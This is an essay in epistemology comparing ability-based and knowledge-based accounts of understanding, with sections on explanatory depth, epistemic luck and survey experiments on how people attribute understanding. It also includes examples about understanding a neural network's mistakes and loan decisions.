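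Grimm's claim is about changing the values on a map, whereas Wilkenfeld's also covers changing the map itself. Suppose Cara learns that her patient's eye drops block the effect of histamine on the eyes. She deletes the arrow from *S* to *X* and predicts that pollen will now give him only a runny nose. Ben can cross out the third sentence on his list, but he may not see what else that changes.

Wilkenfeld lets the standard for understanding vary with the context. A student may count as understanding the French Revolution in an introductory history class, but not in a room full of experts. J. Adam Carter replies that we should instead say the student understands it less well than the experts do. That seems better, because the student can do the same things in both rooms.

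A second objection is that people can skilfully manipulate a representation that is entirely wrong. A conspiracy theorist may have consistent answers to every what-if question. Wilkenfeld could deal with this by also requiring that the central parts of the representation be true. Then being able to manipulate a representation would be only part of understanding.

### The case for plain knowledge

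Kareem Khalifa holds that understanding why something happened is knowing a correct explanation of it. He accepts that such understanding takes abilities but calls them "especially unspecial" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Scientists use them whenever they test explanations against one another and keep the one that does best.

Khalifa starts from the premise that a person who understands why p has a true belief that q explains p. This belief must come from reliable cognitive abilities rather than a guess. He concludes that these abilities must include the ability to tell good explanations from bad ones. For example, a doctor who says that pollen explains a patient's runny nose and itchy eyes should have considered a cold and ruled it out because colds seldom make people's eyes itch. She can do this with the reasoning people use to explain everyday events, without any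 special faculty.

Khalifa treats knowing a good and correct explanation as an ideal that people can approach by degrees, much as Kelp does with maximal understanding. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a doubt about this ideal. Someone might know exactly how and why Michelangelo carved his *David* but have little idea why the statue is beautiful. Khalifa can reply that this person's explanation answers a different question, and that anyone who understands the statue's beauty better has a better explanation of why it is beautiful.

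Sullivan challenges the ability view more directly by arguing that even the simplest knowledge requires abilities. Mel looks at a traffic light and sees that it is red. He knows this because he used his eyesight, and would also have got the colour right if the light had been green. Jane guesses that it is red and happens to be right, so she doesn't know. A detective who can tell honest witnesses from liars has a more demanding ability, but using it still gives him ordinary knowledge of facts.

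Sullivan contrasts these abilities with a potter's ability to centre clay on a wheel. Nobody learns this just by watching videos, because their hands have to get used to the feel of the clay. But someone who can't centre clay can still understand why potters do it before raising the walls of a vase. Sullivan concludes that understanding-why is more like the detective's knowledge than the potter's know-how.

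Sullivan then goes through Hills's list of abilities. The daughter already follows an explanation when she understands her father's sentence. Explaining something in one's own words is answering a question, which the daughter can already do if someone asks whether matches caused the fire. Drawing a conclusion takes judgement, as the detective's work does. On similar cases, Sullivan points out that a person who knows something must also be able to get it right under slightly different conditions. She thinks that someone who can do this can also say what would have happened in those conditions, for example that AA batteries would not have started the fire.

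This last step is doubtful. If the light had been green, Mel would have been right about it because he would have looked and seen green. He needn't know anything about what makes the lights change. Similarly, if matches had caused the fire, the daughter would have known it because her father would have told her. Yet she still can't say whether AA batteries would have burned the house down. What-if questions test whether someone can say what would happen in different circumstances, and a person may be unable to do that even if they would have held true beliefs in those circumstances.

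Sullivan's main point holds despite this objection. She shows that understanding why something happened is unlike a manual skill, and that a philosopher can't prove such understanding is more than knowledge just by pointing out that it involves abilities. She leaves open whether what we grasp is a proposition.

Other defenders of the knowledge view don't rely on the doubtful step. Paulina Sliwa holds that the father understands the fire better simply because he knows more about why it happened. Amber Riaz holds that full understanding is a kind of "hyper-knowledge", which covers why p is so, why similar things are so, and why the differences between the cases matter. On their view, Ben could catch up with Cara by learning more facts.

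### Cases that could decide between the two views

The most direct test is to give Ben the facts. Suppose he memorizes the answers to all 81 combinations without seeing how they follow from the arrows. Then the patient starts using the eye drops. Cara deletes an arrow, but Ben's list doesn't cover eye drops, so he has no answer. Ability theorists will say he never understood hay fever, while knowledge theorists will say he lacked one more fact, and they can say the same after each new failure.

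If they always do so, no example of this sort could refute them. But they would then have to say which facts understanding requires, and the natural answer, "whatever Cara can work out", mentions an ability. A better reply is that Ben lacks one piece of general knowledge, namely how the arrows combine. The views would then differ only over someone who knows this general fact but can never use it. It isn't clear that such a person really knows it, and if he doesn't, the dispute is more about how to describe Cara than about what she can do.

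Kelp argues against the ability view by imagining a being that knows every fact, including what follows from what, but is entirely passive and never draws an inference. He says this being surely understands everything. An ability theorist can reply that a potter keeps her skill while asleep, so a being that never draws inferences may still be able to draw them. Kelp's case works only if the being *couldn't* draw them, and then it is much less obvious that it understands.

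A case of ability without knowledge would count against Khalifa. Finnur Dellsén describes Alice, who has failed every piece of schoolwork this year and then proves Pythagoras' theorem without help. As far as she can tell, this attempt is no better than the others, so Dellsén thinks she isn't justified in believing her proof. He says she understands the theorem anyway, which would mean that understanding isn't knowledge. Hannon replies that her grasp of how the steps fit together justifies her belief, whatever her record. This reply is convincing if Alice can see why each step follows. If she only found the right steps by luck, she isn't justified, but then she doesn't understand the theorem either.

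How people talk partly supports both sides. Hills admits that "you understand why p but you do not know why p" sounds wrong, which suggests that understanding why includes knowing why. But "she knows why the house burned down but doesn't understand why" sounds natural when said of the daughter. Both judgments fit a mixed view, on which understanding why something happened is knowing why and being able to use that knowledge on new questions. Anyone who thinks Richard understands the Challenger disaster, even though he doubts his own correct explanation of it, still has a reason to question whether understanding why includes knowing why.

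### What each account would require for a trained model

Suppose the small network that classifies handwritten digits labels a certain 7 as a 1 because the top stroke is short. An engineer claims to understand why.

On Hills's account, the engineer must be able to explain the mistake in her own words and expect the network to misread other 7s with short tops. She should also be able to explain similar mistakes. If the network reads a 9 as a 4, for example, she might point to a gap at the top of the loop. On Grimm's account, she must be able to work out how changing the image would affect the output. If someone lengthens the top stroke, she should expect the network's score for 7 to rise and its score for 1 to fall, and she should know which other changes would make no difference.

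De Regt's criterion separates her from the woman with the printout, who can get the network's answers only by exact calculation. The criterion is sufficient for intelligibility but not necessary, so failing it doesn't prove that the woman with the printout lacks understanding. But it does mean that her correct answers are no evidence that the network is intelligible to her.

Wilkenfeld would look at what the engineer does when the network surprises her by reading a short-topped 7 correctly. If she understands the network, she should be able to revise her picture of it and get the next few cases right. How well she has to do this would depend on the setting, with less required in a classroom demonstration than in a hospital where the digits are drug doses.

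On Khalifa's account, the engineer must know the correct explanation. If the thickness of the pen caused the network's mistake, and short-topped 7s merely tend to come from people with thick pens, she doesn't understand the mistake, however many of her predictions come true. She must also have a reliable way to rule out rival explanations like this one, perhaps by redrawing the same 7 with a thinner line. Sullivan would add that doing so takes the same sort of judgement the detective uses.

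Suppose the engineer tells her manager that the short stroke caused the mistake, and he believes her. Philosophers also disagree about whether people can pass on understanding by telling, but Sliwa would probably say that he now understands the mistake a little. Hills would say that he doesn't understand it until he can deal with the next misread digit himself. If he also has no way to decide whether the short stroke or the thick pen caused the mistake, he falls short of understanding on Khalifa's account too.

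## How deep an explanation must go

The story of the girl who hears that batteries burned her house down is a retelling of an example by Pritchard. In the original, a boy can tell a teacher who asks that faulty wiring burned his house down, but he knows as little as the girl about how the cause could start a fire. Pritchard thinks that if a second teacher then asked the first whether the boy knew why his house had burned down, she could say yes, even though the boy doesn't understand why.

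Wilkenfeld, Plunkett and Lombrozo (2015), in *Depth and deference*, generalize from this example to the hypothesis that people require more explanatory depth to attribute understanding than to attribute knowledge. Depth is how far an explanation reaches into the mechanism behind a fact, and how many further questions it answers. The boy's explanation has almost no depth, an electrician's has a lot, and most people's explanations of most things are in between, so a theory of understanding needs to specify how much depth is enough.

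Pritchard (2014), in *Knowledge and understanding*, sets a fairly high bar for understanding. He rejects the view that understanding is knowledge of causes, partly because someone can have that knowledge without understanding. He instead treats understanding as a cognitive achievement, which on his view means overcoming an obstacle or using significant ability. But some understanding comes easily, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Someone who notices that her tumble dryer is unplugged seems to understand at once why it isn't working.

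### Litmus paper and onions

Bradford Skow thinks a person can know that a strip of litmus paper turned red because someone dipped it in acid, yet not understand why it turned red. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks she would also need to appreciate how or why the acid turns the paper red. The example is part of Skow's (2016) argument, in *Against Understanding (as a Condition on Explanation)*, that philosophers can't find out what an explanation is by asking what produces understanding. If people can know a correct explanation and still not understand, a lack of understanding doesn't show that the explanation was bad.

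Grimm replies that demanding mechanisms would rule out most everyday understanding. People who chop onions seem to understand why their eyes are watering, though few know that a cut onion gives off an irritating gas. Sliwa, who defends the knowledge view, says such people do understand, but perhaps not very much.

Skow's demand also has no obvious stopping point. Acid adds hydrogen ions to the dye in the paper, and this changes which colours of light the dye absorbs. Someone who learns this can then ask why an extra hydrogen ion has that effect, and the answer involves quantum mechanics. If understanding a cause always required understanding how it works, nobody would understand anything until they understood fundamental physics. Skow could require only one step, but then he would need a reason for stopping there.

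The two examples support opposite conclusions, perhaps because a cook can answer several what-if questions without knowing the mechanism. Anyone who cooks knows that her eyes stop watering soon after she stops chopping, and that a bigger pile of onions makes it worse. Someone who has only heard that acid turned a strip of paper red may not know whether vinegar or soap would have done the same. Knowing the mechanism would still help the cook, because if she knows about the gas, she can work out that a fan would help before trying one.

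### Keeping only what makes a difference

Michael Strevens argues in *Depth* (2008) that a good explanation contains only the factors that made a difference to what happened. On his account, we find such an explanation largely by removing the factors that made no difference, so adding detail does not in itself make an explanation deeper.

Strevens starts with a true description of causes from which the event follows, then removes each part or makes it less specific, as long as the event still follows. Suppose a loose connection heated a wire with white insulation to 612 °C next to a dry wooden beam, and the beam caught fire. He can remove the colour of the insulation, because the fire follows without it. He can also loosen "612 °C" to "hot enough to set wood alight". But he has to keep the beam, because without it there was nothing to burn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the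 example of a gas, whose molecules exert weak forces on each other over long distances. These forces make no difference to whether the pressure rises when someone squeezes the gas, which is why Strevens thinks a model can falsely set them to zero.

The boy's explanation contains hardly any detail, but it isn't deep in Strevens's sense because it leaves out the heat, which made a difference. Wiring can be faulty for years without starting a fire, so the fire doesn't follow from the fault alone.

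He could also learn the complete explanation by heart without grasping it. In *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, Strevens (2024) proposes, roughly, that a person grasps a property to the extent that she can recognise instances of it. A boy who recites "a loose connection overheated" but couldn't tell a loose connection from a sound one would not have grasped that part.

Strevens's account also limits the regress. The behaviour of electrons in the wire matters only so far as it made the wire hot, and many different arrangements of electrons would have done that. But his account is about which explanation is best, and someone with a worse one may still understand. It doesn't settle how much worse an explanation can be and still give understanding.

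### Kelp's scale and its threshold

In *Towards a Knowledge-Based Account of Understanding*, Kelp (2017) puts complete and maximally well-connected knowledge of a phenomenon at the top of his scale of understanding. He includes connections because someone could learn each fact about a phenomenon from a different informant and never put the facts together. A person's knowledge is well connected when her beliefs rest on one another in a way that reflects her knowledge of which facts explain or support others.

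Kelp doesn't have a general measure of how close someone is to the top, and he doubts that counting known facts would work, since understanding can be broad or deep. He does give a sufficient condition for one person to understand something better than another. Let $B$ be the set of a person's beliefs about the phenomenon, $K$ the knowledge that bears on how well they understand it, and $G$ the connections within that knowledge. Then person 1 understands it better than person 2 if

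$$B_2 \subseteq B_1, \qquad K_2 \subset K_1, \qquad G_2 \subseteq G_1$$

In words, person 1 has all of person 2's beliefs, knowledge and connections, and knows something more besides.

Kelp uses this condition against Jonathan Kvanvig. On Kelp's reading, Kvanvig measures understanding by how informative and coherent a person's beliefs are, provided they are largely true. Suppose a biologist arrives at a theory through careful research, and the founder of a sect makes up the same theory, along with the same data, because it suits his interests. The two have the same beliefs, so Kvanvig has to say they understand the phenomenon equally well. Kelp says the biologist understands it better, because he knows things the founder merely believes. This seems right, although philosophers dispute whether someone whose beliefs are true by luck, as the founder's are, can understand the phenomenon at all.

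But the condition covers very few real comparisons. Suppose a student knows half of what an expert knows and has one false belief that the expert doesn't share. The expert plainly understands the subject better, but the condition isn't met because the expert doesn't hold all of the student's beliefs. Kelp admits that the condition is far from a full account.

His answer about the threshold is more useful. Someone understands a phenomenon outright if she is close enough to the top of the scale that she would probably succeed at any task the context requires, given the necessary skills and favourable conditions. Primary school teachers discussing an exam may say that an eight-year-old understands human evolution, while a committee hiring a biology professor would deny it. The child's place on the scale is the same in both conversations, just as a man can count as tall in an office but not on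 a basketball team without changing height. So Kelp can agree with Carter that a student doesn't lose understanding by walking into a room full of experts.

Kelp's account is about understanding a subject, but the same idea works for understanding why something happens. A cook who wants to stop someone's eyes watering only needs to know that onions are the cause, but a chemist who wants to invent a new dye that detects acid needs to know more than that acid turns litmus red. Grimm and Skow could then both be right about their own examples, but only because the depth of explanation that understanding requires would vary with the task.

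### Four experiments on depth

All of these arguments depend on judgments about examples, and philosophers' judgments may not be typical. Berit Brogaard has also argued that some of the examples are unfair, because they compare understanding why something is so with knowing that it is so, rather than with knowing why. In Ernest Sosa's example, someone knows exactly how two grains of sand in a desert lie in relation to each other, which hardly seems like understanding anything. But this person doesn't know why the grains lie that way either.

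Wilkenfeld and colleagues made that comparison in four experiments with American adults recruited through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants read about someone's explanation of an event, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that this person "knows why" or "understands why" it happened.

The first experiment had 142 participants. Some read about a man who has learned a few facts about Mercury and about general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. He has heard that the theory explains some oddities in Mercury's orbit, but he can't answer any further questions about this. Others read about a man who has learned much more about both subjects but has never connected them. Each participant rated either the man's knowledge or his understanding. The man who had never connected the subjects got low ratings for both. The man who had heard about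 the explanation got higher ratings, and they were significantly higher for knowledge than for understanding (p = 0.014, which means that a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 1.4% of the time if people treated the two words alike). The published test seems to cover only about 92 of the 142 people, because the researchers left out a third group, who read about a man with false beliefs.

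In the second experiment, 99 participants followed a student called Edward over several days. At first he can't say why the dinosaurs died out. Then he learns that an asteroid killed them, but not how. Next he learns that debris from the impact blocked the sunlight and stopped plants from growing normally, though he still can't say why other asteroids didn't do the same damage, or why debris blocks more light than clouds do. Finally he can explain all of this. At each stage, half the participants rated his knowledge and half rated his understanding.

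Ratings of Edward's knowledge and understanding both rose at every stage. They didn't differ significantly while he was ignorant, but knowledge was rated higher at each of the other three stages. The gap remained at the last stage, when he could explain the complete mechanism, which is a little surprising. If knowledge and understanding differed only in how much depth they require, the gap should close once someone can explain something in enough depth for both.

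The third experiment had 65 participants and the fourth had 47. They read eight stories in random order, each about a different person who accidentally leans on the Alt and Z keys and makes an "X" appear on a computer screen. Dillon, at the second level of depth, can say only that pressing the keys caused the X. Damien, at the eighth, has learned more than anyone else about the software and hardware involved, down to the physics. This time each participant rated both knowledge and understanding. Knowledge ratings were again significantly higher than understanding ratings at some of the shallower and middle levels (the second, third and fourth in one experiment, and the second, third and fifth in the other), but not at the deepest level.

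### Whom people would consult

The keystroke experiments also tested a proposal about why people distinguish understanding from knowledge. Wilkenfeld and colleagues suggest that saying someone understands something helps others identify experts to consult on related problems. In the third experiment, participants rated whether each character would be a good person to ask on a game show how to make an X appear, and a good person to ask about a technical computer problem.

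For each participant, the researchers then calculated the correlation between these ratings and the ratings of knowledge and understanding across the eight levels. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of ratings lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means there is no linear trend. They averaged the correlations over participants. The fourth experiment repeated this with more direct questions about whether the character could do the task himself and whether he could advise someone else.

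| Rating of the character | Correlation with "knows why" | Correlation with "understands why" |
|---|---|---|
| Third experiment: good to ask about making an X | 0.865 | 0.864 |
| Third experiment: good to ask about a computer problem | 0.678 | 0.735 |
| Fourth experiment: could make an X, or advise on it | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Fourth experiment: could solve a computer problem, or advise on it | 0.62 | 0.72 |

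Knowledge and understanding were equally good guides on the single fact, but understanding was the better guide on related problems in both experiments, by a statistically significant margin.

The third experiment included a question about economics to check whether participants simply thought the better-informed characters were cleverer. Of the 65 participants, 34 gave all eight characters the same rating on this question, so no correlation could be calculated for them. Among the rest, knowledge and understanding correlated equally well with the economics ratings. The extra link between understanding and expertise therefore seems to be limited to the character's own field.

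These results are good evidence that ordinary speakers share Pritchard's judgment to some extent. The gap between knowledge and understanding appeared with three different subjects, whether participants saw only one of the two words or both. But the samples are weaker than they look, because the researchers excluded 349 people (188, 43, 63 and 55 from the four experiments) and kept 353. They probably excluded most of them for wrong answers about what they had read, and people who read carefully enough to pass may be more sensitive than others to differences between words.

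The case for the proposed purpose is weaker. Suppose someone gives these invented ratings to four characters, from the shallowest to the deepest:

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows why | 1 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Understands why | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Good to consult | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 |

The last row has a correlation of 0.98 with understanding and only 0.84 with knowledge. Yet this person may never have used the word "understands" to find an expert. She may just think that understanding something and fixing a computer both take depth, while knowing why something happened takes less. Wilkenfeld and colleagues accept that a correlation doesn't show what attributions of understanding are for, and that they haven't proved that people base these attributions on depth.

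Their measure of depth would not satisfy Strevens either. Much of the physics that Damien knows made no difference to whether the X appeared, since a computer built from quite different parts could have shown the same letter. Knowing that physics might still help him repair a broken machine, but that reason for consulting him has little to do with explaining this X.

### What attributions of understanding are for

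Hannon (2019), in *What's the Point of Understanding?*, also asks what purpose the concept serves, but he starts from human needs. People want explanations out of curiosity and to predict and control their surroundings. Nobody can work out everything alone, so they need a way to identify others who can explain things well. Hannon proposes that "understands why" mainly serves to identify such people, and then checks whether a concept with that purpose would match how people use the phrase.

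Suppose a presidential candidate has memorised a paragraph on climate change. He can recite that burning fossil fuels produces too much carbon dioxide, but he has no idea what a greenhouse gas is. He has given an explanation, and Hannon thinks he may even know it to be correct. But he isn't a good explainer, because a good explainer can usually also elaborate, answer related questions and tell correct explanations from incorrect ones. Someone who saw the milk spill but can't speak or write is a harder case. Hannon says that this person can still explain the spill to himself, and that being unable to tell others counts against him no more than being out of their reach would.

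On this view, knowledge instead marks the point where people can reasonably stop inquiring. A visitor looking for Yankee Stadium needs a passer-by who knows where it is, but the visitor doesn't care why it is there. Pritchard thinks inquiry should normally go further. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he would expect someone who learns that the Moon's gravity causes the tides to keep asking until she sees how. Hannon agrees in the case of the owner of the burned house, who wants an explanation, but not in the case of someone who only wants to find his car keys.

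Hannon's proposal helps explain why depth matters. People who want an explanation often have a follow-up question, and the boy couldn't answer it. The proposal also suggests why the required depth varies, because a good explainer for a class of eight-year-olds may be a poor one at a scientific conference. But the expert in the keystroke experiments differs somewhat from Hannon's good explainer. Ratings of understanding in those experiments were as closely related to the ability to solve a computer problem (0.726) as to the ability to advise on one (0.716). People may well say that a mechanic who fixes every engine but explains badly understands engines, because he is useful too.

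The word also serves this purpose less well when people apply it to themselves. Hannon mentions the illusion of explanatory depth, which the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described in 2002. People often say they understand something but turn out not to when asked to explain it.

### Three people and one model

Suppose a bank uses a neural network to decide on loans, and the network turns down a man with £12,000 of debt. Three of the bank's employees each have to understand the network.

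The loan officer has to tell the man why he didn't get the loan and what he could do about it. She knows that his debts were too large for his income, and that the network would have approved him if they had been below £9,000. On Kelp's view she understands the refusal well enough, because she can do what her job requires. Strevens would add that her explanation is no worse for leaving out the exact values of the network's parameters, since slightly different values would also have led to a refusal. The exact values would matter if she had to explain why the network gave him a score of exactly 0.4127.

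The auditor has to find out whether the network treats people from some neighbourhoods unfairly, and she can learn very little about that from one man's refusal. She needs to know how the decisions change, over thousands of applications, when someone alters only the postcode, and whether the network can infer the neighbourhood from other information, such as the branch where a person applied. She needs a broad understanding of the network's decisions, but not a detailed one of its internal workings.

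The engineer has to repair the network after the bank changes how it records income, so she needs to know which parts of the network use the income figure and how they combine it with the other figures. She needs a deeper explanation than the auditor does. But she might know all of this and still not know that applicants from one part of town do worse.

The engineer therefore doesn't rank above both of the others. She and the auditor each know things that the other doesn't, so Kelp's condition for better understanding ranks neither above the other. Each could meet the threshold for her own task but not for the other's.

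It is therefore risky to say that the loan officer "understands the model". If people think about such cases as they did about the keystrokes, a colleague who hears this will be more likely to ask her whether the network is unfair to a neighbourhood, which she can't answer. Saying "she knows why it turned the applicant down" is less likely to mislead the colleague.

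## Whether understanding can be a matter of luck

The loan officer could be right about the refusal by accident. Suppose a software fault shows most of the bank's staff the reasons another applicant was refused, but she happens to see the correct ones. Many philosophers would deny that she knows why the network turned the man down, because she could so easily have been wrong. Whether she understands why is a separate question. If she can understand why despite the luck that keeps her from knowing, then understanding is not a kind of knowledge.

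### Kvanvig and the Comanche

Jonathan Kvanvig argued in 2003 that luck can do exactly this. His example is a reader who learns from a history book how the Comanche, a Native American people, came to dominate the southern plains of North America. She can now answer any question about it correctly, from memory. But most other books on the subject are full of errors, and she had no reason to prefer the accurate one. Wilkenfeld, Plunkett and Lombrozo (2018), in *Folk Attributions of Understanding*, set out his argument in steps:

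1. Knowing a body of information involves knowing a number of the truths in it.
2. Knowing a truth requires a connection between mind and world that isn't accidental.
3. Understanding doesn't require such a connection.
4. So understanding a body of information doesn't require knowing it, and isn't a kind of knowledge.

The third step is the controversial one. Kvanvig agrees that the reader's beliefs must be true, but he thinks understanding otherwise depends only on whether she sees how the pieces of information explain one another, not on how she got them. De Regt's account and Wilkenfeld's own also set no condition on where a person's theory or representation came from.

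The philosopher Richard Foley imagined lightning striking a swamp and assembling, by pure chance, a man with an enormous number of true beliefs. Foley thought this Swampman would know a great deal. Here too, Kvanvig thinks the man would understand a great deal without knowing anything.

### Grimm's chestnut

Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, argues that luck undermines understanding just as it undermines knowledge. In his example, a blacksmith likes to heat his anvil until the chestnuts on it burst, and to time his swing so that the hammer grazes each one as it bursts. One day he forgets to heat the anvil, and the blow itself shatters the chestnut. Becky, a passerby, concludes that the hammer broke it. She is right, but if the anvil had been hot, she would have drawn the same conclusion and been wrong. Grimm thinks she neither knows nor understands why the chestnut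 shattered.

Grimm thinks that whether a reader understands the Comanche depends on whether the book is a good source. If its author invented everything and every claim happened to be true, a reader might follow the logic of the story, but she wouldn't understand the actual Comanche or know anything about them.

Grimm is more willing to credit the Comanche reader with knowledge and understanding if her book's author was a careful expert and only the neighbouring books were bad. He borrows a case from John Hawthorne, in which six children each pick a book at random and look up the capital of Austria. Only one book gives Vienna. People asked which child knows the capital tend to pick the one who read "Vienna", and Grimm agrees. So the Comanche reader may well have both knowledge and understanding. If she had first believed twenty books of lies on other subjects, we would be less willing to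 credit her with either.

Grimm's differing verdicts on Becky and the child can be reconciled, even though both were lucky in their surroundings. If the chestnut had been different, Becky would have held the same belief, and it would have been false, whereas a different book would have given the child a different belief. This contrast also matters for the next case.

### Pritchard's two kinds of luck

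A shepherd sees a shaggy dog in his field and mistakes it for a sheep. A real sheep is standing behind the dog, so his belief that there is a sheep in the field is true. This is Gettier luck, in which something comes between the belief and the fact that makes it true. A driver who sees a real barn in a county full of fake barn fronts has environmental luck instead. She sees the barn properly, but she could easily have stopped at a fake and believed it was a barn.

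Pritchard holds that environmental luck and Gettier luck both rule out knowledge, but only Gettier luck rules out understanding. In his example of environmental luck, Nero comes home to find his house in flames and asks a firefighter what happened. She tells him, correctly, that a faulty breaker box caused the fire. Most of the other people in uniform are on their way to a costume party and would have given him a false answer. Pritchard thinks Nero understands why his house burned down but doesn't know why.

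Pritchard's reason is that he counts understanding as an achievement, and a person must owe an achievement mainly to their own ability. The shepherd owes his true belief to the position of the dog. Nothing comparable comes between Nero and the facts, so Pritchard gives him the credit. It isn't obvious that Nero deserves it, since he relied mostly on the firefighter.

### Khalifa's objections

In *Understanding, Grasping and Luck*, Khalifa (2013) doubts both halves of Pritchard's verdict. He holds that understanding requires the ability to evaluate explanations reliably, which Nero may lack. He compares two other people at a fire, Tommy and Mira. Tommy can tell real firefighters from fake ones but would believe any explanation a real one gave him. Mira can't tell real from fake, but she can recognise the correct explanation whoever offers it. Mira clearly has the better claim to understand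 the fire, and nothing in Nero's story indicates that he has her ability.

Khalifa also thinks Nero may know the cause after all. When Jesse James's mask slips during a bank robbery, a bystander who happens to be in the right place recognises him. The bystander was lucky to get the evidence, but he knows who robbed the bank. Nero was likewise lucky to get good evidence. If he had asked a partygoer, he would have believed the cause was something else, whereas the driver would have believed "that's a barn" even in front of a fake one. The Comanche reader is in Nero's position, so neither example clearly separates understanding from knowledge.

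The comparison with the bystander isn't perfect. Boyd (2020), in *Environmental Luck and the Structure of Understanding*, discusses a similar comparison with a detective who could easily have missed a vital clue. Unlike the detective, who was only in danger of missing the clue, Nero was in danger of believing something false about the fire. Pritchard could use this difference to defend his claim that Nero lacks knowledge.

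Khalifa therefore gives a cleaner case. Fiona, a fire investigator, examines the ruins thoroughly and concludes, correctly, that the breaker box caused the fire. But a grounding wire shorted at the same moment. The wire played no part in the fire. If it had been the cause, it would have left the same traces, and Fiona would still have blamed the breaker box. Khalifa says she isn't a reliable evaluator and doesn't understand why the fire happened, because she failed to rule out a rival explanation that could easily have been true.

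Khalifa allows that someone may insist Fiona understands the fire a little. But he argues that an investigator who could rule out the wire would understand it better, so lucky understanding would be a second-rate substitute for knowledge. That seems right. Another of his examples is less persuasive as a test of understanding. Fiona's colleague Keisha concludes only that either the box or the wire caused the fire, and Khalifa calls her the more reliable evaluator. She is more careful than Fiona, but she can't say why the house burned down.

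### The fire next door

In Boyd's own case, every house in the neighbourhood is on fire. Claudius stops at Nero's, where a trustworthy electrician tells him that a faulty breaker box caused the fire. Claudius correctly works out for himself that the wires overheated and set fire to the wood around them. But the city has fitted every house except Nero's with a new type of box. When these boxes fail, they throw sparks onto whatever is stored in the basement. At any other house, Claudius would have been told the same truth about the breaker box, but he would have been wrong to conclude that the wires overheated.

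Boyd concludes that Claudius doesn't understand the fire at Nero's house, because he doesn't realise that it is an exception and so would explain the other fires wrongly. Belkoniene (2022), in *Reassessing Lucky Understanding*, replies that Claudius understands this fire perfectly well but lacks information about which other fires are like it. He would correctly explain a fire at another house with an old box.

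Belkoniene supports this with an example from physics. Crystals scatter X-rays into sharp patterns, which scientists explained by the fact that a crystal's atoms repeat at regular intervals. In 1984, Dan Shechtman and colleagues reported materials that give sharp patterns without that repetition. The explanation covered fewer materials than scientists had thought, but it was still right for ordinary crystals, which they had understood all along. The example is convincing on this point, although physicists had tested their explanation on many crystals and Claudius has seen only one fire.

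### Misleading counterevidence

A person can also be right for good reasons and then encounter misleading evidence that she is wrong. Suppose a librarian mistakenly tells the Comanche reader that the author of her book made it all up. She is no longer justified in believing what she read, so on most accounts she no longer knows it. Finnur Dellsén claims that misleading counterevidence like this doesn't destroy understanding. In his example of Alice and her proof, her bad school record is also misleading evidence against the proof.

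Dellsén's claim is plausible as long as the reader goes on using the explanation. Even if the librarian's mistake removes her justification for believing it, she can still give the same answers about, for example, what would have happened if the Comanche had had fewer horses. But if she believes the librarian and stops relying on the book entirely, she no longer accepts the explanation, so on Dellsén's own view she no longer understands.

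### What ordinary speakers say

Philosophers on both sides appeal to intuitions about these cases. Wilkenfeld and colleagues asked American adults about versions of the cases, using the same seven-point ratings as in their experiments on depth.

| Experiment | Participants | Lucky case | Effect of luck | Knowledge against understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 154 | Chestnut, lucky surroundings | None found | No difference found |
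| 1 | (same) | Chestnut, true hallucination | Down to about the midpoint | No difference found |
| 2 | 46 | Both chestnut cases, each person rating both words | Hallucination again near the midpoint | No difference found |
| 3 | 80 | Swampman | Slightly lower | No difference found |
| 4 | 82 | One accurate Comanche book among many bad ones | None found | Knowledge higher |
| 5 | 98 | Comanche book by a hallucinating author | Mostly lower | Knowledge higher |

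In the hallucination version of the chestnut story, Becky has accidentally eaten a hallucinogenic plant, and what she "sees" happens to match what the blacksmith is really doing. Participants rated both her knowledge and her understanding lower than when she saw the hammer break the chestnut, but higher than when she had a false belief about the cause.

The Swampman, Richard, could explain Mercury's orbit using general relativity. Participants still gave him high ratings, which is surprising because his beliefs are even less connected to the facts than a hallucination caused by a plant. They may have been impressed that he could answer almost any question, or they may have given Becky lower ratings because her mind was malfunctioning. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

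Kvanvig's prediction failed in all five experiments, because luck never lowered ratings of knowledge without also lowering ratings of understanding. Pritchard's view did a little better. As he would expect, people attributed understanding in lucky surroundings and were less willing to do so after a hallucination, but they treated knowledge the same way. Grimm was wrong about how people would judge Becky in the ordinary chestnut case, but largely right that judgments of knowledge and understanding go together.

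In the last two experiments, as in the earlier ones on depth, people agreed more readily that the reader knows than that she understands. In the fifth experiment, the hallucinating author lowered agreement that the reader "knows why", "understands why" and "understands the history", but had no significant effect on "knows the history", an exception no one had predicted. This exception deserves little weight because it disappeared when Wilkenfeld and colleagues asked 107 other people to choose between "really knows" and "only thinks she knows", and likewise for understanding.

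The main result also calls for some caution because it rests on the researchers' failure to find differences. The first three experiments had only about 20 people for each combination of story and question, too few to detect a small difference. The researchers excluded 250 people and kept 460. Including those who had failed the comprehension questions did not materially change the results of the first four experiments, but it made some results of the fifth no longer significant.

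### What trained philosophers say

If the distinction between the two kinds of luck is subtle, people with training might be better at applying it. Carter, Pritchard and Shepherd (2019), in *Knowledge-how, Understanding-why and Epistemic Luck*, recruited philosophers through blogs as well as members of the public, and kept 448 participants. In one story, Kate wants to know what caused a chemical reaction. She picks up the only working instrument on a table of sabotaged ones, and it correctly shows that the cause was oxygen. In a control version, all the instruments work. The average ratings for this story and a similar one were:

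| Participants | Attribution | Luck | No luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less training | Understands why | 5.58 | 5.60 |
| Less training | Knows | 5.67 | 5.88 |
| Master's or doctorate in philosophy | Understands why | 5.35 | 5.24 |
| Master's or doctorate in philosophy | Knows | 4.73 | 5.49 |

The trained philosophers' ratings seem to fit Pritchard's theory, with luck lowering knowledge but not understanding. But luck's effect on knowledge ratings did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.232). It did differ significantly for a separate pair of stories about knowing how to do things such as change a light bulb, though these stories have no bearing on understanding.

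The results also varied with self-rated expertise in epistemology. Among the 24 people who rated theirs as high, luck lowered the score for understanding from 5.85 to 4.64 and the score for knowledge from 5.38 to 3.55, which is much closer to Grimm's view. Among the 61 who rated theirs as moderate, the score for understanding was higher with luck (5.58) than without it (4.65), which no theory of understanding predicts.

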